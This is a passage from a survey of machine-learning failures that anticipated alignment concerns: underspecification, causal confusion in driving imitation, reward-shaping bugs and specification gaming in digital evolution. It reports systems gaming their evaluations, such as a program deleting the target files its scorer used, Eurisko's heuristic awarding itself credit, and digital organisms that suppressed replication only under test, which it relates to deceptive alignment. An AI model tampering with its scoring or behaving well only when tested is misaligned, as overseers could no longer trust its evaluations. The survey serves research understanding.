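D'Amour and colleagues ascribed no goals to their models, which assign labels, probabilities or scores and do not act, so the parallel with alignment failures is only partial. A ResNet that fails on four out of five pixelated pictures shows capability misgeneralization. BERT's reliance on word overlap is closer to goal misgeneralization, but a rule for labelling sentences is not a plan for achieving something. The experiments support the premise that test scores do not fully determine a model's behaviour, including in systems built for clinics. Testing whether models with equal scores can also differ in their goals would require an agent.

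Comparing seeds can also miss the failure that worries alignment theorists most. If robots learn about doors more easily than about dirt, every copy will learn the rule about doors, and comparing the copies will show no difference. D'Amour and colleagues said that their method underestimates the problem, because they mostly varied only the seed and engineers make many other arbitrary choices. They were more hopeful about repairs, since if the intended model is already among the equally good ones, engineers can add a constraint that selects it without losing test performance. In a preliminary trial, the team removed the time of day from the inputs of a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients, because the model might have used it as a clue to hospital routine. The model did as well on the ordinary test as before.

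The paper's main text cites no alignment theory. D'Amour and colleagues wrote that underspecification was already well documented in machine learning, but that researchers had neglected its consequences for real-world use. They connected it with work on sets of equally accurate models and on causal inference. Hubinger and colleagues had published the alignment version, with its imagined maze of red doors, a year earlier. However, the wish to put medical models into hospitals is enough to explain the experiments at Google.

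### Training for conditions nobody has seen

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) wanted to train models that would stay accurate when conditions changed. *Invariant Risk Minimization* begins with a classifier that tells cows from camels by whether the background is green pasture or beige desert. Engineers normally pool their pictures and shuffle them. The paper proposed keeping pictures from different places separate, because a spurious correlation is likely to vary from place to place, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same.

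Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in two sets of pictures. In the first set, 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 80 per cent of the camels on sand. In the second, both figures are 90 per cent. (*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) uses the same two percentages to explain the method.) A model that uses only the ground should give a picture with grass an 80 per cent chance of showing a cow in the first set and a 90 per cent chance in the second, so no single setting is best for both, while a model that uses the animal itself can keep the same setting for both sets.

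Invariant risk minimization turns this into a condition on training. It splits the model into a part φ that extracts features from the picture and a part w that turns the features into an answer. In the notation of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), with L_e for the loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ L_e(w∘φ) over φ and w, such that w is the best possible answer-maker for φ in every environment e

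Without the condition, this is ordinary training on the pooled data (empirical risk minimization). The condition rules out features such as grass, because the best w for them differs between environments.

Invariant risk minimization comes from research on causation, and Bottou describes its aim as finding the mechanism behind the data instead of modelling its surface. It has a weakness that resembles underspecification. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simplified setting, that a model can match the ideal invariant model on nearly all the training data and an ordinarily trained model on the small remainder. Such a model comes very close to satisfying the method's invariance condition, but it behaves like an ordinarily trained model in new environments that are far enough from the training ones.

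Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four people who proposed the method, then gave it a demanding test in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They noticed that researchers had compared such methods using different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so they built DomainBed, a shared testbed with seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks, using all but one of a dataset's domains for training and the remaining one for testing, and gave every method the same search for good settings.

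With settings chosen on data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent, invariant risk minimization 66.0, the group-robust training of Sagawa and colleagues 65.5, and the best of the nine methods 67.2. No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Ordinary training also beat the earlier published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with, probably because they used a larger network, randomly altered the training images and tuned the settings carefully. They claimed that a fair comparison had removed most of the special methods' apparent gains, but did not claim that these methods could never work.

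Colored MNIST shows why progress was hard. Arjovsky and colleagues made this dataset by colouring handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label, but not reliably across domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using results from the test domain, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5. When they used only the training domains, the scores were 51.8 and 52.0. Invariant risk minimization could find a better rule, but held-out scores from the training domains were not enough to identify the settings that found it, just as they are not enough to choose between seeds.

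Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned how realistic some of their own datasets were, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect labelled cartoons to train on. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic task. Five months later, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from a new camera site. Its 23 authors included people at a drug-discovery company and a French agricultural research institute, which suggests that many fields had encountered the problem.

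### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training is still hard to improve on. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no alternative training objective significantly improved overall results, and that several made them worse. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine signals such as video and sound, and concluded that specialized methods improve results only marginally.

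Some of their own figures show larger gains than that summary suggests. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method reached 78.2 per cent, against 69.9 for ordinary training, and on kitchen videos with sound the gap was five points. In sentiment analysis the best method led by only one point, with 66.6 per cent against 65.6. But the method that did best on the kitchen videos came last on the motors, so an engineer with a new task would not know which method to pick. Even the best result on the motors was far below the 99.9 per cent reached by networks trained directly on the target conditions.

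Newer methods have also improved results on PACS, one of DomainBed's datasets, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists scores of 83.8 per cent for ordinary training, 81.1 for invariant risk minimization and 87.3 for the best newer method. The top-scoring methods there change the design of the network as well as the objective, so the gain may not come from discarding spurious cues more effectively. PACS is also becoming a poor test. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that the advantage of its own method over ordinary training shrinks or disappears for the largest pretrained models. One likely reason, which *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises, is that such models are trained on a large part of the web and may already have seen similar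 pictures, including sketches.

Seeds still matter in current systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model six times, changing only the seed. On held-out recordings of the kind used in training, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy that had scored best on the familiar kind of recording did worst. In a second collection, the model performed worst for Black speakers, and their error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The team identified this as the pattern D'Amour and colleagues had described.

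All six copies started from the same trained parameters, so the differences arose during a short final stage of training. The seed's influence grew when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, then shrank when the data roughly doubled to 960 hours and included more varied speech. Ginjala and colleagues studied only one family of models, in English, and six runs give only a rough estimate of how much such copies vary.

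Many researchers still do not check how their models vary across random seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 papers on language processing. More than half of the papers used seeds in a potentially risky way, and 24 relied on a single fixed seed. Cost is a serious obstacle to repeating the whole of training. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, because researchers lacked the material to study the question. The largest model has 410 million parameters, only slightly more than the BERT that D'Amour and colleagues trained five times in 2020.

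## Driving policies that imitate the wrong cause

A classifier that mislabels one picture still receives the same next picture, but a car that steers badly changes what its camera sees next. That makes shortcuts more dangerous in behavioural cloning, in which engineers train a policy to predict an expert's actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the method as a form of supervised learning. Engineers record an expert, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ until its actions match the recorded ones. If X_t is what the camera showed at time t and A_t is what the driver did, training looks for

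min over θ of Σ ℓ(π_θ(X_t), A_t)

where π_θ is the policy and ℓ measures how far its action is from the driver's. The method needs no reward and no trial and error on the road, and engineers can collect the recordings from large fleets of cars with human drivers.

Suppose the trained policy steers slightly too far to the left. The expert kept to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few pictures taken from the edge, where the policy is likely to steer worse and drift further out. The policy causes its own distribution shift, a problem researchers had analysed by 2010. With DAgger, a well-known remedy from 2011, engineers let the policy drive, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it got into, and add the answers to the training data. Engineers can also disturb the expert's driving during the recordings. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for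 Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) nudged the steering at random and trained their policy on the expert's corrections.

### The brake light

A policy trained on recordings of good driving can also learn the wrong cause for the expert's actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrated this with two imaginary networks of the same design. Model A receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both models fit the recordings, but only model B drives well. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

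A hypothetical example shows why training favours a policy that relies on the brake light. Suppose a recording of 10,000 frames contains 50 stops, and at each stop the driver brakes for 20 frames and the light follows one frame behind. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes two errors per stop, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver releases the pedal, so it agrees with the driver on 99 per cent of the frames. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges 2 per cent of the frames will score worse, even on held-out recordings. On the road, however, the first policy never brakes, because the light starts off and comes on only after the car brakes.

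Extra information hurts here because the driver's earlier braking is a confounder, a common cause of both the light and the driver's current action. The earlier braking turned on the light, and a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The light predicts the driver's action as long as the expert drives, but once the policy drives, the light reflects the policy's own last action. De Haan and colleagues called this failure causal misidentification in their text, but "causal confusion", from their title, became the usual name.

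Somebody could find out whether the light causes braking by switching it on and off by hand and watching whether the driver brakes. Recordings alone may not be enough to tell. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard statistical test on MountainCar, a toy task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Three inputs, two of them real causes of the expert's action, each shared between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with that action. After accounting for the previous state and action, none shared more than 0.03 bits, so all three would have been ruled out as causes under the test.

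### From noticing the failure to producing it

De Haan and colleagues produced the failure on purpose in MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In each task, one policy could see the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. For a second policy, the team replaced that input with noise or, in the games, left the number off the screen. Both policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the second policy approached the expert's performance, while the first needed many more to catch up or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored lower when it played.

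Their evidence from driving came from experiments by Wang and colleagues, who had trained two policies of the same design in the video game GTA V and given one of them the car's recent path as an extra input. That policy predicted the expert better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989, but drove worse. It scored 145 for distance driven, against 269 for the policy without the history. It averaged 2.94 human interventions against 1.30, and 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the collision counts varied widely.

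Muller and colleagues, in a 2006 paper on off-road driving, and Bansal and colleagues, in 2019, had both found that giving a policy information about the past could make it worse at imitation. Bansal and colleagues responded by randomly hiding inputs that could reveal past actions. According to de Haan and colleagues, neither team attributed the problem specifically to the policy learning the wrong causes. Practitioners had noticed the failure more than a decade before de Haan and colleagues, who were also working on imitation, first described its general form. De Haan and colleagues cite no alignment theory, and their funding came from NVIDIA, Google and Berkeley DeepDrive, a centre for research on automated driving.

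The team tested candidate causes by acting on them. They trained one network to imitate the expert with any subset of its inputs hidden. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, which is more than a billion for the 30 numbers that described a frame of Pong. The team therefore ran the network with a few subsets at a time, fitted a weight to each input from the total rewards, and used the weights to choose the next subsets. Alternatively, they asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions.

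In MountainCar and the hopping robot, a few dozen episodes of play were enough to identify the true causes. DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers to do comparably well in MountainCar and tens of thousands for the robot. The new method also repaired the policies in Pong and one other Atari game, but asking the expert did not work in any of the Atari games. The team had not tried the method on realistic driving, where testing selections by letting the policy act would require bad policies to drive, at least in a simulator.

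### Cars that stop and never restart

Codevilla and colleagues looked for causal confusion in CARLA, a driving simulator, and found cars that stopped and did not start again. In their recordings, a stationary car, such as one at a red light, nearly always stayed stationary in the next moment. The policy received the car's speed as an input and learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The researchers called this the inertia problem and counted a case whenever a car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

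The share of journeys that failed because of inertia rose with the amount of training data. Codevilla and colleagues explained that most driving is repetitive, so a larger dataset adds repeated behaviour faster than variety. The table shows results for their best design on roads without traffic. Timeouts include journeys in which the car never restarted.

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
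|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

The collapse appears only in the last row, and more data helped in the new town with familiar weather. Chance in training may explain part of this unevenness. Two of the team's models that differed only in random seed failed in different ways in dense traffic. One hit other vehicles more often, and the other stopped too much.

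As a partial remedy, the team also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the picture, so that it would learn visual signs of when to move. In the new town and weather, this raised success on empty roads from 66 to 90 per cent, but some cars still stalled. The team, from Toyota's research institute and a computer vision centre in Barcelona, identified the stalling as a new instance of causal confusion. They took the general idea from a 2018 workshop version of de Haan and colleagues' paper, so they did not arrive at it independently.

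Driving researchers still use both names. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) measures an "inertia rate" and notes that a policy can lower it by using more throttle, but this causes more collisions. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports far fewer stalls with its method, though some cars still froze at traffic lights. On busier roads, the movement of other vehicles could get a stalled car going again.

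More recent work concerns planners, which choose the car's path. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes designs that let a planner rely on the car's own motion instead of the scene in front of it. Testing against recorded drives can hide this, because a car's next few metres are easy to guess from its last few. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) says causal confusion is why such systems perform worse when they have to drive in a simulator themselves. Its method outperformed earlier ones on a demanding simulator test but completed only 48.64 per cent of the tasks. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still lists the problem as open, and expresses doubt that the gains from adding language models to driving systems come from causal reasoning.

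### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A policy can also go wrong because the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies this in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that whichever box gets opened holds the prize. That is correct as long as the expert chooses. But if the model picks a box at random and treats the pick as the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half.

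Ortega and colleagues called this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about where the prize is:

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½

The model can keep making this error despite contrary evidence. A second example has five slot machines. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, and an expert plays the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any one other machine, to a third of what they were. But if the model also counts its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies the odds by six, so overall they double. In one of the three runs shown with this error, the model played machine 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times.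 In another, it settled on a different wrong machine. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it mostly played the best machine by the end.

In training, the expert can correct the model by showing, after the model acts, what it would have done instead, much as in DAgger. But Ortega and colleagues stressed that more data does not remove the bias, and they regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem. They expected little harm where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

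The paper's first five authors belonged to DeepMind's safety analysis team, so it is poor evidence of what practitioners would have found on their own. But Ortega and Daniel Braun had already described the problem in 2010, in work on adaptive control. Ortega and colleagues also distinguished it from confounding in what a model observes. Later writers disagree about the boundary. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) reserves "causal confusion" for cases without hidden variables, such as the brake light, while Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, also applies the idea to cases with hidden variables. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot in a maze has a compass that the wind disturbs. Policies that rely on the compass steer the robot into walls when the wind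 changes.

### An agent that relied on the timer

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn to rely on similar cues without an expert to imitate. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving to the right. Heatmaps showed that one agent's choices depended heavily on the scoreboard and timer, which change as Sonic advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the team blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

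To study the effect in isolation, they kept the rules of a task fixed and changed only what the agent saw:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state of the game, f shows it the same way on every level, g_θ shows it differently on each level θ, and h combines the two. On a single level, an agent can do equally well using f, g_θ or a mixture. D'Amour and colleagues later studied this kind of underspecification in classifiers. Larger networks often generalised better, and in one test they memorised fewer levels. Researchers continued to study *observational overfitting* under that name, for example in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

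Song and colleagues wrote that learning theory motivated them, and they linked their work to causal inference. Two of them did part of the research as OpenAI Fellows, so they may have met people who worked on alignment.

### Wrong goal or plain failure

In the driving recordings and in *Sonic*, the feedback was correct but consistent with more than one rule, so whether these failures count as goal misgeneralization depends on whether the systems stayed competent. De Haan and colleagues' definition covers every case in which "cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions", whether the policy remains competent or not. It treats a car that drives smoothly past its destination and one that swerves into a ditch as the same kind of failure, provided each relied on a false cause.

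Codevilla and colleagues came closer to separating clumsy driving from competent copying of the wrong behavior, because they recorded whether a journey ended in a collision or a timeout. A car that waits forever at a green light is doing what the expert did at a red one, so its failure isn't clumsiness. But the experiment shows only that the car tends to stay still once it has stopped, and nothing suggests that it would act to stay still if something moved it.

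Song and colleagues measured failure as the difference between average reward on the training levels and on all levels. An agent that falls into a pit and one that runs skilfully to the wrong place can lose the same amount of reward, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. The team also trained agents on the platform game CoinRun and again reported only the reward. Alignment researchers later used the same game to tell these two kinds of failure apart.

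## Reward and fitness bugs in evolution and reinforcement learning

Driving policies and game-playing agents can fail even when their feedback is correct. Researchers have also encountered specification gaming, where the feedback itself is faulty, since at least the early 1980s. Many of the reported cases come from digital evolution, in which researchers breed programs, circuits or simulated animals inside a computer.

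*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories, chosen from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists. The people behind the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand, but the team picked what it called the "greatest hits", and some contributors were recalling events from twenty years earlier. The team's impression was that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

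### How a fitness function steers evolution

An evolutionary algorithm begins with a population of candidates, such as a few hundred random control programs for a walking robot. A formula called the fitness function scores each one, for instance by the distance the robot covers before it falls. The algorithm copies high scorers more often, changes the copies at random and scores them again. After many generations, nearly all the candidates descend from ones that scored well. Unlike a racehorse breeder, who can also look at the horses, the algorithm selects using only the score.

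In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the small neural networks that turned their joints. He wanted creatures that moved across land by their own effort, and he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during a simulated life of ten seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

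A hypothetical example shows why evolution favoured falling over crawling. Suppose each creature is scored on its average speed over ten seconds. An early creature with clumsy legs crawls one metre, averaging 0.1 metres per second. A rigid four-metre tower topples, moving its centre two metres sideways and averaging 0.2. An eight-metre tower averages 0.4. A random change that adds height raises the score immediately, whereas legs help only when several joints move in the right order. Sims prevented creatures from scoring by falling by letting each one settle before he measured its speed, so it had already used up the energy from its initial height.

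Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, found in 2008 that closing one loophole can open another. He bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a tower that did not move. He then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, and some very tall creatures did almost ten times better than before. From the scores alone, this looked like a large improvement in jumping, but when Krcah watched these creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot swung high into the air.

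The measure was at fault in these cases, but Sims's physics simulator also had bugs. It moved each body part forward in short time steps and treated its speed as constant within each step. This worked for ordinary motion, but the errors added up when a part moved very fast, so swimming creatures could gain energy from nowhere by twitching small parts of their bodies. Another bug threw a creature into the air if it knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way. After Sims fixed the simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

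Sometimes a surprising solution is what the researchers wanted, even though they had not imagined it. In work published in 2015, a team looked for ways a damaged six-legged robot could still walk. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no gait could exist if no foot touched it. But the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution and Sims's towers as the result of a misspecified fitness function. The search worked the same way in both cases, so the distinction depends only on what the researchers intended.

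### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg, introduced in 2009, repairs faulty software by evolution. A programmer supplies a set of tests, GenProg makes altered versions of the faulty program, and the versions that pass more tests leave more offspring. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

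In another experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations of ordinary progress, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, though they were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave full marks to every program in the population. In a third project, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none.

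The first and third cases come from a 2013 publication and the second from a 2010 one, so all three predate Bostrom's book. The researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions. Language models that write software have since exploited their tests in similar ways.

The empty list satisfied the tests as written without changing them, but the program that deleted the files changed the materials the researchers were using to judge it. This failure is more worrying because a better definition of success does not help if the system being scored can alter the scoring. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had encountered a case of this around 1983 with a program called Eurisko.

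Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new ones. Lenat (1983) presented dozens of examples of its discoveries in different fields. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet within a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how a fleet designed by Eurisko won the national championship in July 1981.

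Every concept in the program had a number called Worth, with a maximum of 1,000. The concept "Energy Gun", for example, started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed how cheaply armour could stop such guns. Each concept also had an entry for its creator. Johnson reports that these entries all read "Lenat" at first, but more and more of them later named the heuristic that had produced the concept.

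Heuristic 59, one of the first that Eurisko wrote, soon had almost the highest possible Worth, a score meant to measure a heuristic's usefulness. It had discovered nothing, but had recorded itself as a discoverer of valuable findings made by other heuristics. It could do this because Eurisko's heuristics could rewrite the record of credit.

During the Traveller work, Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results each morning and removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable. He attributed about 60 per cent of the tournament win to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko. With so much human correction, a heuristic that received unearned credit was a nuisance but unlikely to do harm.

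### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Charles Ofria, a specialist in digital evolution, described a case from about 2001 that looks more like something from alignment theory. Ngo and colleagues cite the research in which it arose. Ofria's digital organisms were short programs that copied themselves. They had no fitness function, and those that copied faster left more descendants. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain computing tasks.

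Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, but improvements in copying speed got in the way, so he tried to block those improvements. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself there. If it was faster than its parent, the system destroyed it. Copying speed stayed constant for a while, as he expected, and then began to rise.

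He eventually found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they seemed not to replicate, and back in the main population they replicated faster than their ancestors.

Selection alone can produce this. Suppose a thousand mutations each make an organism copy itself faster, and one of them occurs in an organism that stops copying when it meets the test inputs. The test destroys the other 999 faster organisms. The survivor copies itself faster than the rest of the population, so its descendants soon take over. The more reliably the test removes organisms that copy quickly during it, the larger the share of the remaining fast organisms that stop copying when tested.

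Alignment theorists worry that a trained system might behave well while its developers test it and differently once they deploy it. Hubinger and colleagues called one version of this deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective behaves as its developers want during training so that they will not change it. Such a model understands its situation and plans ahead, whereas Ofria's organisms only responded to particular inputs. Good behaviour that appears only in tests can therefore arise in systems far too simple to deceive anyone on purpose, so a developer who catches a system behaving this way cannot conclude that it planned to.

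Ofria's procedure was also unusually likely to produce the problem. His test filtered every mutation over a great many generations, so a population had many chances to adapt to it. A system has no such opportunity when developers run a test once, after training.

His first repair was to draw the test inputs at random from the same range that the organisms met in normal life, so that no organism could tell the two settings apart. Copying speeds still rose, though the repair helped. The organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time, at random. On a simple reckoning, an organism that performs a task with probability p gets through the test with probability 1 − p and afterwards enjoys the benefit a share p of the time, so its expected gain is in proportion to

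p(1 − p)

This is zero for organisms that always or never perform the task, and it is greatest when they do so half the time. Ofria finally succeeded by giving up the separate test. He tracked copying speed along each line of descent in the main population and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

A similar regularity undermined a 2015 experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who wanted to evolve neural networks that learned within their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were which in every generation so that networks could not inherit the answers. Some networks with hardly any connections did very well, even though they ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. Presenting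 the objects in random order solved the problem.

Lehman and colleagues list this case, too, under misspecified fitness functions. But the networks got correct feedback for everything they ate, so they had learned a shortcut, as the image classifiers had. Researchers in digital evolution sorted their surprises by how they experienced them and had no particular need to distinguish a wrong objective from a correct objective that two solutions could satisfy.

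### The bicycle that rode in circles

A reinforcement-learning agent starts out acting more or less at random. If it earns a reward only for reaching a distant goal, it may never get there and so never learn. Engineers therefore often add small rewards for progress. They call this shaping, a term from behavioural psychology, where trainers reward an animal for each step towards the behaviour they want.

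In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used these methods to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to Klassen's (2016) account of their paper in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

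If the bicycle rides in a circle of 50 metres' radius centred 1,000 metres from the goal, each lap takes it 100 metres closer and then 100 metres further away. If the reward were proportional to the distance covered in moving towards the goal, with no deduction for moving away, ten laps would earn as much as riding all the way to the goal.

A large reward for reaching the goal does not solve this. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points and ends the ride, while each lap earns 10 points as the agent approaches the goal and loses none as it moves away. Ignoring what the agent would earn on the way to the goal, ten laps earn as much as reaching it, and further laps earn more. Raising the reward to 1,000 points only moves the break-even point to the hundredth lap.

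Penalizing the agent for time may not help either. In Klassen's example, the agent loses 1 point for every step but gains 3 for a step in the right direction. A step forward therefore nets 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever.

### Extra reward that cancels out

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards for progress safely. The engineer gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

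F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. An agent that returns to its starting state therefore gets no net extra reward, just as a walker who returns to the start of a mountain walk has gained no net height.

In a loop of four places with potentials of −15, −10, −5 and −10, where the goal has a potential of 0, the agent receives +5, +5, −5 and −5 as it goes round, so a lap earns zero instead of 10. The agent is still rewarded for each step towards the goal, but it loses the same amount when it moves away. It can collect the 100 points only by reaching the goal.

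The formula gives the same protection on every possible route. Over n steps that begin in state s₀ and end in state sₙ, the extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the route gets longer. If γ is 1, the proof assumes that the task always ends, and the engineer gives the final state a potential of 0. In either case only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started, not on what it did.

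The same holds for single decisions. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With the extra reward, this becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

If two actions were worth 12 and 9 points in a state with a potential of 5, they are now worth 7 and 4, and the first is still better by 3. The best policy for the shaped task is therefore also the best policy for the original one.

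Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too, but any other change can make a worse policy score highest, unless the engineer knows more about the task. They traced several "bugs" already well known among users of shaping to extra rewards that did not have this form.

The engineer still has to find a useful potential. The ideal choice would be the total reward that the best policy earns from each state, but an engineer who knew that would have nearly solved the problem already. The paper's experiments used estimates instead. In one, an agent crossed a grid on which each move worked 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The researchers estimated the steps still needed by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. A state ten squares from the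 goal therefore had a potential of −12.5.

The theorem guarantees that adding potential-based rewards does not change which policy is best under the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. Adding them to Sims's measure of speed would have left falling over as good a strategy as before. This approach could fix the bicycle problem because the original task, reaching the goal, was right and only the reward added as encouragement was wrong. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy quickly, which depends partly on its initial estimates.

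According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer algorithms have solved the original problem without shaping, teaching a single agent to ride a bicycle to the target. Researchers still build on the shaping theorem, however. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends it to describe every change to a reward that leaves the best policies unchanged, for use in research on inferring rewards from human behaviour and other data.

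Researchers trying to make agents learn faster produced both the bicycle example and its remedy more than a decade before *Superintelligence*. Russell, one of the people who explained the problem in 1999, later helped shape alignment theory and became one of the best-known researchers to warn about machines with badly chosen objectives.

### Fixed and passed on by word of mouth

Evolution researchers seldom followed up on their surprising results as far as Ng and colleagues did. Lehman and colleagues write that the field usually treated such results as obstacles. Researchers fixed the bug, changed the experiment and told the story to colleagues, often as comic relief in a talk. Most of the stories were never published, according to Lehman and colleagues, because surprise is subjective, the bug usually had nothing to do with the question under study, and journals expect an account of the experiment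 that finally worked.

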